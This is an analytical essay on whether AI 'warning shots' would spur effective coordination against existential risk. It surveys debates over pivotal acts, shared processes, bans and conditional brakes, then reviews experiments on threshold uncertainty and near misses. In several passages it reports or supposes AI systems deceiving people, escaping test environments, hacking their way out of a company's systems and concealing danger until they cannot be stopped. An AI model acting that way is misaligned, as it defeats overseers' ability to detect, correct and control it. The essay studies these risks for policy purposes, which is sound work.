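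Gwern thinks this will keep happening. He expects an AI's early attempts to deceive people or escape to look amateurish, because a competent attempt would not fail. He compares them to a small child threatening to kill someone. Adults laugh because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nothing comparable guarantees how an AI will turn out. Investigators of industrial accidents also tend to find several earlier faults that workers had noticed and got used to, taking the lack of terrible consequences as evidence that the faults were harmless. Sociologists call this the normalization of deviance.

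Gwern's argument is too strong if taken literally, because it implies that people would not respond to any number of near misses. People do sometimes recognize a warning, as OpenAI did when it called the July breach a warning shot. But he is right that an incident does not determine how people interpret it. Someone who promises to worry "when there is a real warning shot" can explain away each one as it comes. A commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests asking politicians and military leaders to agree beforehand that a particular demonstration would mean something had to be done.

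People can get used to small changes until a large total change causes no alarm. *The Lemoine Effect*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a version of this habituation for AI. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA system was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, when the technology is still weak, and others rightly dismiss it. The alarm is then hard to raise again, even when the technology has caught up. The supplement predicts that this will happen with deception and escape attempts, which have already occurred in crude forms. If it does, each small incident will lower q, and people will respond only to something too large to dismiss, if at all. Researchers have begun to test experimentally whether people habituate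 this way.

People alarmed by a warning may still draw the wrong lesson from it. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the same supplement, argues that a superintelligent AI would not make clumsy mistakes, so any disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping make a biological weapon, the chatbot's developer could cite the disaster as a reason to build more capable AI, saying that a cleverer model would have seen through the trick.

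People may also learn that something is wrong without learning how to fix it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers usually can't trace a model's bad behaviour to a particular part, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. A warning is therefore less useful to anyone hoping to repair the technology. This matters less for a halt, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, because people can stop building something without knowing exactly what is wrong with it.

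Finally, an incident may divide the public. People could hear different accounts of who was to blame, depending on their news sources, long before investigators finish. They also fear different things from AI, including unemployment, surveillance, harm to children, autonomous weapons and extinction. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 played on one fear that most Americans shared, but an AI incident might alarm only the people already worried about that kind of harm. These divisions would probably produce several competing responses rather than none, which is a bigger problem for a coalition than for a government agency that can act on its own authority.

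### Eight criteria for a successful warning

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the 2026 post introduced earlier, combines many of these points into eight criteria and applies them to particular kinds of event. The table gives the criteria and the post's reasoning about two of the cases.

| Criterion | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-driven attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
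| Likely | The event is plausible on present knowledge. | Plausible: AI already lets more people do dangerous work on pathogens. | Plausible: attackers have hit infrastructure without AI, and AI agents have carried out other breaches. |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the worst. | Doubtful: governments might have no attention left for AI. | Quite possible: the necessary abilities already exist. |
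| Visceral | It makes a strong impression. | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life. |
| Sudden | People feel it as a single moment. | Yes | Doubtful: attacks may worsen gradually. |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what the audience thought plausible. | Yes | Only if the damage, or the AI's skill, is extraordinary. |
| Attributed | People believe that AI caused it. | Very hard | Fairly easy |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development. | Weak | Weak, at least at first |
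| Response available | Well-placed advocates have a workable policy ready. | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

A pandemic caused by an AI-assisted attack would shock people, but it would be a poor warning in almost every other respect. Investigators still dispute where the 1918 influenza began. After an attack, they would have to establish that someone had made the pathogen, and then that AI had made an important difference. Epidemiologists can trace how a disease spreads, but their methods reveal little about what software its maker used.

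An AI company's own records might not help either. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have kept the conversation only if their systems had flagged it as dangerous, and a safeguard that failed to block a request may well have failed to flag it too. Skilled attackers would also avoid services they expected the provider to monitor closely. The records would therefore provide the best evidence about the least careful attackers, who are perhaps also the least likely to succeed.

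Even if investigators proved the connection, doctors and officials would probably be using AI to fight the disease, and people have long expected great medical benefits from it. The obvious policy response would be to prepare for the next pandemic, for instance by using AI to screen orders for synthetic DNA. None of this would limit the development of more capable AI. The post argues that even preparedness probably wouldn't improve much, since it improved surprisingly little after COVID-19.

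An attack that police stopped in time might be a better warning than a pandemic. If they arrested someone with a half-made pathogen and a computer full of AI conversations, AI's role would be easy to establish and governments would not be overwhelmed. A foiled attack would be less visceral, but it might do more to persuade security officials, who would see the evidence first. The post lists foiled biological misuse among the cases it has not yet analysed.

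Cyberattacks are easier to attribute to AI. In the breach of Mexican government agencies, how quickly the attackers changed their code showed that they were using AI, and in 2025 Anthropic itself reported an operation that had used its Claude Code tool. Whether an attack makes an impression seems to depend mostly on how much it disrupts daily life. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, which led to queues and panic buying. A 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was more sophisticated but left little impression outside the security community.

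The weak point is again the expected backlash against AI. The skills that make AI useful to attackers also make it useful to defenders, so companies can present each attack as a reason to adopt more of it. If a hostile state attacked during a wider crisis, people would blame the state rather than AI. The post acknowledges that repeated, severe disruption might eventually convince the public that defensive AI could not keep up. Its military cases have a similar problem, because commanders who see AI work well usually want more of it. Ukraine's General Staff credits robotic platforms with cutting casualties by as much as 30%, which most people would see as a reason to use them.

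### Whether a warning must meet every criterion

If a warning had to meet all eight criteria and had an independent 80% chance of meeting each, it would succeed 17% of the time. In the simple model, "likely" and "timely" would give a w of 0.64, and the other six criteria would give a q of 0.26. Their product, 17%, is far below the 40% threshold in the model's first example. With four independent chances of this kind, however, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 52%, which is above the threshold.

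Neither calculation should be taken at face value, because the criteria are not independent of one another, and neither are successive warnings. A shocking event also attracts investigators and reporters, who make attribution more likely. If people became used to warnings, each would have less effect than the last, but a public that had half accepted the first might be more receptive to the second.

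The criteria are also probably not all necessary. A warning clearly has to happen, and in time. But the post concedes that society might recognize the danger without a sudden event, though with more difficulty. Surprise may matter less if someone credible predicted the event, because a correct prediction gives people a reason to believe the next prediction. A small audience of experts or officials may not need anything visceral. Even accurate attribution is sometimes unnecessary. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse.

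How much backlash is needed depends on the response one wants. The post favours an immediate halt to work on the most advanced general AI, so it counts an attack that leads only to better-protected power grids as a failed warning. Someone who wanted mandatory incident reports or stronger defences could count the same outcome as at least a partial success. Governments can also restrict a technology they value. A government that came to see advanced AI as a decisive weapon might tightly control who could build it, although its own programme would probably continue.

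A ready response is harder to do without. The officials who wanted to overthrow Iraq's government had their policy before the attacks, and an alarmed public with no workable proposal will probably get whatever measure is easiest to pass. The post leaves this criterion out of its case studies because whether a response is available hardly depends on the type of event. It is also the criterion people can do most to meet before a warning arrives.

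## What the main positions conclude about acting early

Most people in this debate doubt that governments would respond well to a warning, but they disagree about what follows. Some conclude that a small group must be ready to act alone, while others want many institutions to share the work. Some want governments to prohibit the most dangerous AI now. Others would build the means to slow or stop AI development, but use it only when the evidence is strong enough.

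### Why a warning may not rescue a slow process

In early 2021 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, advised people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, to do everything they could to make governments act sensibly on biological risks after COVID-19. He saw this as a practice run for AI. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) concludes that the practice run failed.

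Soares's test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He thought governments should have found this far easier to restrain than AI, because they often fund the laboratories themselves and, in his view, the pressure to continue came from about half a dozen researchers who found the work interesting. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares argued that if governments could not restrain gain-of-function research after a real pandemic, nobody should expect a warning shot to make them restrain AI.

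Not everyone agrees that little changed after COVID-19. One commenter who had worked on policy in Britain concluded that it was easy to influence. Another pointed to cases in which governments acted forcefully, sometimes before any disaster, such as the fixing of the Y2K computer bug and the American Nunn-Lugar programme, which secured weapons left over from the Soviet Union. On this view, how governments respond depends on factors such as whether a threat affects decision-makers personally, how sudden the harm is and whether workable options already exist.

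A defender of Soares replied that Soares was not claiming governments never do anything right. The defender argued that AI is a harder problem than any governments have solved, so a plan that relies on them needs evidence that advocates can make a government perform better than any government ever has. The defender added that the pandemic was probably the closest test anyone would get. This reply answers the list of government successes, but it also makes COVID-19 less important to the argument. If handling AI requires a government to outperform all previous ones, q is low regardless of what happened with pathogens; otherwise, the pandemic is one case among several.

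A further comment put the hope for sane government behaviour on AI at about 10%, on the grounds that governments are large and varied enough to fail at an easy problem and succeed at a harder one. A q of 10% would undermine any plan that relies on a warning. Even if a warning were certain to come in time, the model's other illustrative figures (E = 0.40, C = 0.70) would favour waiting only if L were above about 0.37. Waiting would then make sense because the late options were nearly as good as the early one, and the warning would add little to the case for it.

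In 2021, effective altruists had been advising on pandemics for only a few years, and by 2041, which is still fifteen years away, the same people would be more senior. Soares took this reason for optimism fairly seriously, but he doubted that good advisers have much influence. He asked anyone expecting a better response to explain why the voices of reason would be so much louder in 2041 than in 2021.

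He may also have judged too soon. According to one comment on the post, activists in other fields expect to spend six to ten years on a major reform, and an eight-year, $100 million campaign helped win the law that lets Medicare negotiate drug prices. But a campaign that takes that long and starts only after a warning could easily outlast the time available.

### Whether doubt about governments supports acting alone

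The case for a pivotal act is that even if one laboratory builds powerful AI and makes it safe, other projects will continue, and one of them will eventually build an unsafe system. Someone therefore has to stop them, and if governments will not, only whoever controls the first safe system can. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, expected that once a group worked out how to build human-level AI, the world would have only a few years before some system destroyed it, unless a pivotal act or process came first.

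A common objection to pivotal acts is that single heroic acts do not resolve complex situations. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* replies that such a general rule does not help anyone recognise an exception, and that the lack of precedents proves little because AI is so new. This is a reasonable defence of keeping the possibility open, but it gives no positive reason to think that such an act would work.

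Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is very pessimistic on that point. It sets a deliberately low technical target, an AI that can carry out one pivotal feat of engineering without killing everyone, and argues that existing techniques are not on course to reach even that. So a pivotal act may be necessary and still be unlikely to succeed, which means that L and E are both low in the model.

Doubt about governments lowers q, but it can also lower E. A government that would misread a warning might also mistake a laboratory's drastic act for an attack, seize the system or retaliate against the wrong country. In the model's first example, cutting q from 0.7 to 0.3 is enough to favour acting alone. But if the same incompetence also cuts E from 0.40 to 0.30, waiting is very slightly ahead, at 0.31. If it also cuts L from 0.20 to 0.10, because the late options depend on governments too, waiting is worth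 only 0.23 and acting alone is better again. Pessimism about governments makes every plan look worse, and it favours acting alone only for someone who thinks government failure would harm that plan less than the alternatives.

Soares's defender claimed, roughly, that the best companies are closer to the required standard than the best governments are. But companies competing under commercial pressure are not obviously exempt from institutional failure, and the post offers much less evidence about them than about governments.

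Yudkowsky's public recommendations have instead depended on governments. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, he explained that he had not signed a call for a six-month pause because it asked for too little, and he argued for a shutdown instead. MIRI's later campaign for a worldwide halt also depends on governments. Someone who thinks governments are very likely to fail can still ask them to act if they think a laboratory acting alone is even more likely to fail.

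People can also plan for getting no warning without predicting that none will come. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), one reader points out that a 2008 paper from this school explicitly left open how fast AI would take off, but stressed being able to cope with the fastest plausible case.

### Sharing the work among many actors

Andrew Critch, who proposed the term "pivotal process", accepts much of the argument from competition. He agrees that careless AI development could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them probably will. But he rejects the conclusion that the first laboratory with safe AI should forcibly shut down the rest. In two 2022 posts, he argued that planning to do this causes harm years before anyone could carry it out.

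The harm comes from how other people react. Staff change jobs and talk, so rivals learn of the plan. Fearing that the laboratory will attack their equipment or destroy the world by mistake, the rivals hurry to build a powerful system first. The plan also requires employees who are willing to violate property rights and national borders in the name of their own idea of the greater good. A chief executive would have to worry that one of them might leave with the system on a thumb drive and use it against the company. Once the laboratory had a powerful system, its staff would also feel pressure to use it before competitors could respond. In the model, the intention lowers everybody's chances, including those of a group that later decides to wait.

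Under Critch's alternative, a laboratory would show influential outsiders AI abilities they had not believed possible, and those outsiders could then help to regulate. A laboratory will probably develop such abilities before it can build anything capable of a pivotal act. Critch does not object to society having emergency means of disabling hardware that runs out-of-control AI, only to AI companies being the ones who plan to build and use them. He claims only that a shared process is safer and more practical to attempt, and does not predict that it will succeed.

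Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* gives a similar answer to the search for one decisive act. Safe AI systems could help demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unsafe ones would be. For instance, researchers might use them to find and reproduce a case of deception that officials could watch for themselves. If this worked, w would no longer depend entirely on luck, because people could deliberately produce a warning while there was still time to act on it.

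Producing a warning does not guarantee a response. Christiano himself expects no strong consensus until AI systems already pose a meaningful existential risk each year, and thinks the world could well respond in a totally unproductive way even then. A demonstration also needs an audience that trusts whoever arranged it. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, rejected the lesson that AI had gone rogue and warned that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. A break-in staged by an AI company would probably draw more of this criticism than the real one did.

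Yudkowsky complained that Critch's pivotal process sounded gentler only because Critch had left it vague. Yudkowsky had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such plans are frightening, and he saw no way to judge whether Critch's plan was less frightening without the details.

Bensinger argued that a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may become safer in the sense of being less dangerous itself, while leaving the world less safe from others. He compared this to early 2020, when American regulators blocked many COVID-19 tests, which reduced the harm from faulty tests but did much more harm by limiting testing. He expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones already, so extra partners and procedures could make them lose. This objection is strong if only careful projects join the process. They would not fall further behind if the process also bound careless projects,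 but that requires including the developers who least want to join.

Bensinger also objected to making pivotal acts a taboo subject. He argued that even someone who thinks they are 90% likely to be unnecessary should want people to have thought carefully about the 10% chance that they are needed. But Critch's worry about racing applies to laboratories that adopt such a plan, and outsiders can study the options without adopting one. Another commenter thought a laboratory's attitude to pivotal acts would hardly matter, because a safe AI would talk its owners into or out of the act as appropriate. That overlooks the years before such an AI exists, when rivals can judge the laboratory only by its owners' intentions.

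The two sides still disagreed after the exchange. Bensinger thought that if the future is saved, there is about a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process will be what saves it. One of his opponents gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance of being the solution.

### Acting early and together

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks hoping for a warning shot is callous and rests on a mistaken view of how people learn. Her example is an AI that controls equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and a bereaved family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest, and some of the remaining debate might be about end-of-life care.

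Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already hold beliefs it can overturn. ChatGPT was such an event for her. She knew the arguments in linguistics about why machines would struggle with ordinary language, so she saw at once what a fluent machine implied, and within months she had left her job in another field and started the organization. She concludes that a warning's effect is proportional to the work campaigners have done beforehand. She would teach people a general view of the danger rather than specific scenarios, because people tend to mistake scenarios for predictions and then fail to recognize anything that doesn't match them.

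If Elmore is right, q depends largely on campaigners, and their work is worth doing whether or not a warning comes. Her own case is weak evidence of how much campaigning can achieve, because few members of the public will ever know as much about the subject as she did. One reader objected that accidents are useful mainly to engineers, as air crashes are to investigators, and that a pause would deprive engineers of real failures to study. Aviation can learn from crashes because each one does limited damage and people remain who can change the design. Elmore is concerned about a failure that leaves nobody able to do so.

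Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged them to do so "instead of waiting for another warning shot", which implies that at least one warning has already come.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that a ban is urgent because governments could monitor one today but might not be able to later. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them, and one American company dominates their design. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. Within a few years, better algorithms and more efficient chips might make the necessary resources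 small enough to hide, perhaps even for terrorist groups. Members of the treaty would forbid developing superintelligence at home and deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. A commentary for RUSI, the British defence think tank, suggests that Britain could start with a domestic ban and then recruit other states.

This is an argument that L is falling, and it would apply even if a warning were quite likely. A convincing incident in 2031 would be much less useful if nobody could detect a secret project by then.

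Miotti admits that great-power rivalry makes a treaty hard to achieve, but replies that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation. Yudkowsky, quoted by a commenter under Soares's post, doubted that comparison. He argued that AI, unlike nuclear bombs, produces wealth, and produces more of it as it becomes more powerful, up to a dangerous threshold that nobody can locate in advance. Some governments are also openly hostile. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reported that President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI.

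A ban also has to define what it forbids. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed bills for a ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the American bill would prohibit. Better drafting might fix this, although a ban that safely exempts every current system may be easy to evade.

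According to the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objects to a ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence is safe. He argues that nobody can prove this without building it, so the ban would need an officially approved place to build it. In his view, that would give a group of governments, with their armies and police, sole control over the most powerful technology ever made. Supporters of a ban can answer that they could keep it in place indefinitely without approving any such project, but they would then lose the support of people who want only a pause.

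### Building a brake and waiting to use it

Under a conditional position, meant to avoid both a ban now and a rushed response later, governments and companies would build the means to slow AI development, agree on the evidence that would justify using them, and otherwise let the work continue. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" takes roughly this position. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, similarly asked states to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI". Truby, in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, proposes a UN-backed plan with agreed warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and one authorized channel of communication. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers before the point of no return.

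This position is attractive because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is today may still agree on what would change their minds, and because they keep the benefits of AI for as long as the evidence stays reassuring.

The outcome then depends on how quickly the brake works. Suppose convincing evidence appears 12 months before the point of no return, and investigators take 2 months to establish the cause. If governments then need 6 months to agree on a measure and 9 more to set up monitoring and enforcement, they finish 5 months too late. If they have already agreed on the trigger and built the systems for monitoring and enforcement, each of those later steps might take 1 month, and they finish 8 months early. This preparation raises both q and w. It raises w because a warning that would have come too late for an unprepared government now comes in time. But if the evidence appears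 only 3 months ahead, even the prepared government misses the deadline by a month, and if an AI system conceals the danger until it can no longer be stopped, the brake is useless.

Those in charge may also decline to use it, since a company close to a threshold has a strong incentive to reinterpret that threshold. Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous, soon after it said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of them. Yudkowsky warned in TIME that the key thresholds may not be obvious, in which case a laboratory could cross one without knowing.

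Supporters could respond by giving the decision to an outside body, or by making the slowdown automatic unless that body lifts it. Either rule reduces the danger of hesitating but increases the harm from a false alarm. Rivals would also have to accept the body's authority before any emergency, so the conditional position still requires a difficult agreement early. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the UN calls for pacing but said the urgency required practical solutions. The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, would not wait for a trigger. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal to slow research so that superintelligence arrives in 2040, when the world might be ready for it.

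### What each position assumes about w, q and L

None of these writers gives values for the model's probabilities, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | w | q | L | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pivotal act is necessary | Low, or too uncertain to rely on | Very low | Close to zero | E is higher than L, even if both are small |
| Prefer a shared process | Moderate, and higher if researchers can demonstrate the danger | Moderate, if outsiders join in | Well above zero | Planning a pivotal act makes racing worse |
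| Act early and together | Any value | Low without groundwork | Low, and falling as monitoring gets harder | A reasonable chance of early agreement |
| Build a brake first | High | High, once the trigger and powers exist | Moderate, if people would use the brake without a dramatic incident | The response takes less time than the warning allows |

Disagreement about L can matter more than disagreement about warnings. If w stays at 0.7, q at 0.3 and C at 0.70, someone who puts L at 0.05 values waiting at 0.19 and would narrowly prefer a drastic act with a 20% chance of success. Someone who puts L at 0.35 would reject that act whatever they thought about warnings, because even waiting without coordination is better. Each may find the other reckless, although they differ only on a question of fact. Evidence about whether secret projects will become harder to detect, and whether officials would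 act within months of an incident, could narrow the gap.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Suppose two people both put E at 0.40 and waiting at 0.31. One concludes that the small group should act. The other may think that no laboratory has the right to impose an irreversible gamble on billions of people who never agreed to it, and might demand a far larger advantage or refuse altogether. Collective plans raise the same problem in a milder form. Miotti's treaty would punish countries that had not joined, and Ball fears a government monopoly because of who would hold the power, even if the technology worked.

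Attitudes to risk also differ. One of Bensinger's opponents suggested that people who think catastrophe is almost certain are drawn to acts with very uncertain effects because they have little to lose. Bensinger said this did not describe his view. He compared a pivotal act to a particular key, used because nothing else will open a particular lock. To people who doubt that the danger exists, the same act could start a war to prevent a disaster that would not have happened anyway.

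A visible incident can change estimates of w, q and L, but it has much less bearing on whether acting early is legitimate. Someone who thought in June 2026 that no laboratory had the right to disable its rivals' hardware had no obvious reason to change their mind after the July breach.

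## Experiments on clear thresholds, near misses and gradual change

Economists and psychologists have run experiments on some of the behaviour that affects q, the chance that a timely warning produces effective coordination. Participants mostly made decisions about small sums of money or imaginary storms, but the experiments could change one factor at a time, which is impossible in a real crisis.

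### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten students play a game about averting a disaster that would hit all of them. The researchers had climate change in mind but did not tell the players, so the results could apply to other dangers with a threshold.

Each player starts with €31 and can buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each player receives €0.05 for every chip the group buys. If the group buys fewer than 150 chips, each player loses €15. Only 100 chips are available at the lower price, so the group can't avoid the loss without buying some at €1. Before buying, players propose a total for the group and pledge how many chips they will buy themselves, but neither is binding.

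| What the players do | Group total | Payoff with the €15 loss | Payoff if there were no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten buy 15 chips | 150 | €32.50 each | €32.50 each |
| Nobody buys any | 0 | €16.00 each | €31.00 each |
| Nine buy 15 and one buys none | 135 | €22.75 for the free rider | €37.75 for the free rider |

Without the threat of a loss, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each player would do best by buying nothing, whatever the others did, because even a cheap chip costs more than it returns to its buyer. But if everyone bought nothing, they would each end up with €31 instead of €32.50. The threat of a loss makes the game a coordination game. The group then mainly needs trust, because a player who expects the other nine to pay does €9.75 better by paying too, while one who expects them to buy nothing should also buy nothing.

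This works only because the players know where the threshold is. In another version, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 return, a player gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The group would still do best to buy all 200 chips and be safe, which would leave each player with €30. But a player who skipped the ten expensive chips while the others bought all of theirs could expect €38, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

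Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and ran each version of the experiment with ten groups. When the threshold was known, eight of the ten groups avoided disaster, and in each of the two that failed, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, nine groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding disaster, and the tenth had a 7% chance but also failed. Groups facing the uncertain threshold proposed buying more chips on average than those facing the known one (166 against 152), but bought about half as many (77 against 151). Most players (82%) bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

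Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect. When players knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. This suggests that if people already expect an AI disaster to be terrible, a warning shot that shows only how terrible it would be may do little for cooperation.

People who doubt that the danger exists have more reason to free ride. With a known threshold, paying leaves a player in the game with €32.50, while free riding leaves €37.75 minus €15 times the probability that the loss is real. Free riding is therefore better for anyone who puts that probability below 35%. In the earlier example of updating on silence, belief in danger ended up just below 35% without a warning and far above it with one. That difference could affect whether players see any reason to cooperate, but only if they also knew roughly where the threshold was.

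### How precise a warning has to be

The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty there can be before cooperation fails. Each chip reduces the chance of disaster more when the range is narrower, and buying one more €1 chip is worth the price to a player only if the range is no wider than €15 / (€1 − €0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

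| Where the threshold may lie | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 (one had a 7% chance) | 18% |

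The results changed abruptly between 145–155 and 140–160, as the theory predicted. Better information therefore doesn't improve cooperation steadily, since a group could halve its uncertainty from 100 chips to 50 and still fail. Players facing the wider ranges still bought some chips, mostly cheap ones, although buying none would have been in their pure self-interest. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they are probably the same groups and not a second, independent test.

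These players knew from the start how much information they would have, whereas a real warning arrives after people have settled into a pattern. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell) reports a test of that situation with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 per round into a common fund. If the fund fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In round 6, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

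| What the group knew | Average paid in | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then a vague warning ($84–156) | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then a precise warning ($108–132) | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. Its effect on the chance of avoiding disaster was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten groups per version. The vague warning failed partly because it ruled out the low thresholds that an uncertain group could have met by luck, and payments did not rise enough to compensate.

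Even the precise warning left a 39% chance of disaster. A group could guarantee its safety for $132, or only $22 per player, but only two of the ten groups paid that much. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which leaves an even chance of disaster. The warning came with five rounds left, when six players could still pay in up to $120, so almost any group could have made itself safe. If it had come with two rounds left, they could have added only $48. In the terms of the simple model, w is 1 and everyone believes the warning, but q is still well short of 1.

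Uncertainty was less damaging here than in the one-shot games, perhaps because players could see what the others paid. An uncertain threshold may also be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which groups cooperated more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing only gradual harm.

### Why a lucky escape can be reassuring

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people often fail to learn from near misses, even though these offer a warning without the disaster. Students and NASA staff rated managers whose projects had narrowly escaped failure much as they rated managers whose projects had succeeded. In a second experiment, all participants saw data on earlier failures, but only some also read a paragraph about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that people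 count a near miss as a success, feel safer and then take more risk.

Later experiments found a similar pattern with natural hazards. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) studied decisions such as whether to evacuate or buy flood insurance. According to Newswise, both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss, so expertise in risk does not seem to protect much against the effect.

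How a near miss looks considerably affects whether people protect themselves the next time. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants who were told about an earlier hurricane that had passed without consequences were less likely to protect themselves against the next one than those who were told nothing or were told about a near miss with obvious bad effects. The participants told about the harmless hurricane felt more optimistic, though their general appetite for risk was no different.

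*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines how near misses can either encourage or discourage risk-taking. People may see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, which makes the system look resilient, or as one that almost happened, which makes it look vulnerable. Visible damage and accounts that stress luck over good safeguards encourage the second reading. An AI model's escape from its test environment could support either reading. If the developer's monitoring catches the escape within minutes, the developer can truthfully present it as a success for monitoring. If an engineer discovers it only by happening to notice an odd bill, it looks like a warning.

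Presenting a near miss as evidence of vulnerability may achieve less than campaigners hope. Summarizing this research, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) notes that people who hear a near miss described this way take about as many precautions as people who hear about no near miss. On his reading, the description only undoes the false reassurance that a near miss can give. The effect may be larger for AI, because an AI near miss might be the first evidence some people have that the danger exists, whereas everyone in the hurricane studies already knew that hurricanes destroy houses.

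Sandman also argues that being reassured by near misses can be quite reasonable. Safety professionals think they know roughly what share of near misses turn into accidents, so to them more near misses mean more danger. Other people do not know the share, so each harmless episode is evidence that it is small. Someone who starts by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely should put the chance that the next episode ends in disaster at one in three after one harmless episode, and at one in ten after eight. Hardly anyone can claim to know the share for AI, so this reasoning applies to experts too. However, the calculation assumes that the next episode resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each involves a more capable system.

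Reasonable updating does not explain all of the experimental results. Dillon reports in *Close encounters* that people with different near-miss experiences judge the same stated risk differently. The near miss seems to change how dangerous the event feels, not how likely people think it is. More statistics about AI risk might therefore do little to correct a false sense of safety.

Evidence from real storms is somewhat more encouraging. Dillon describes a study of two hurricanes a few weeks apart in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for the first, which missed them, but the researchers found that this false alarm had only a minor effect on decisions about the second. Campaigners who fear that a premature warning about AI will destroy their credibility may be overestimating the damage, although hurricanes return often enough for people to know that forecasters are sometimes right.

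### Noticing gradual change

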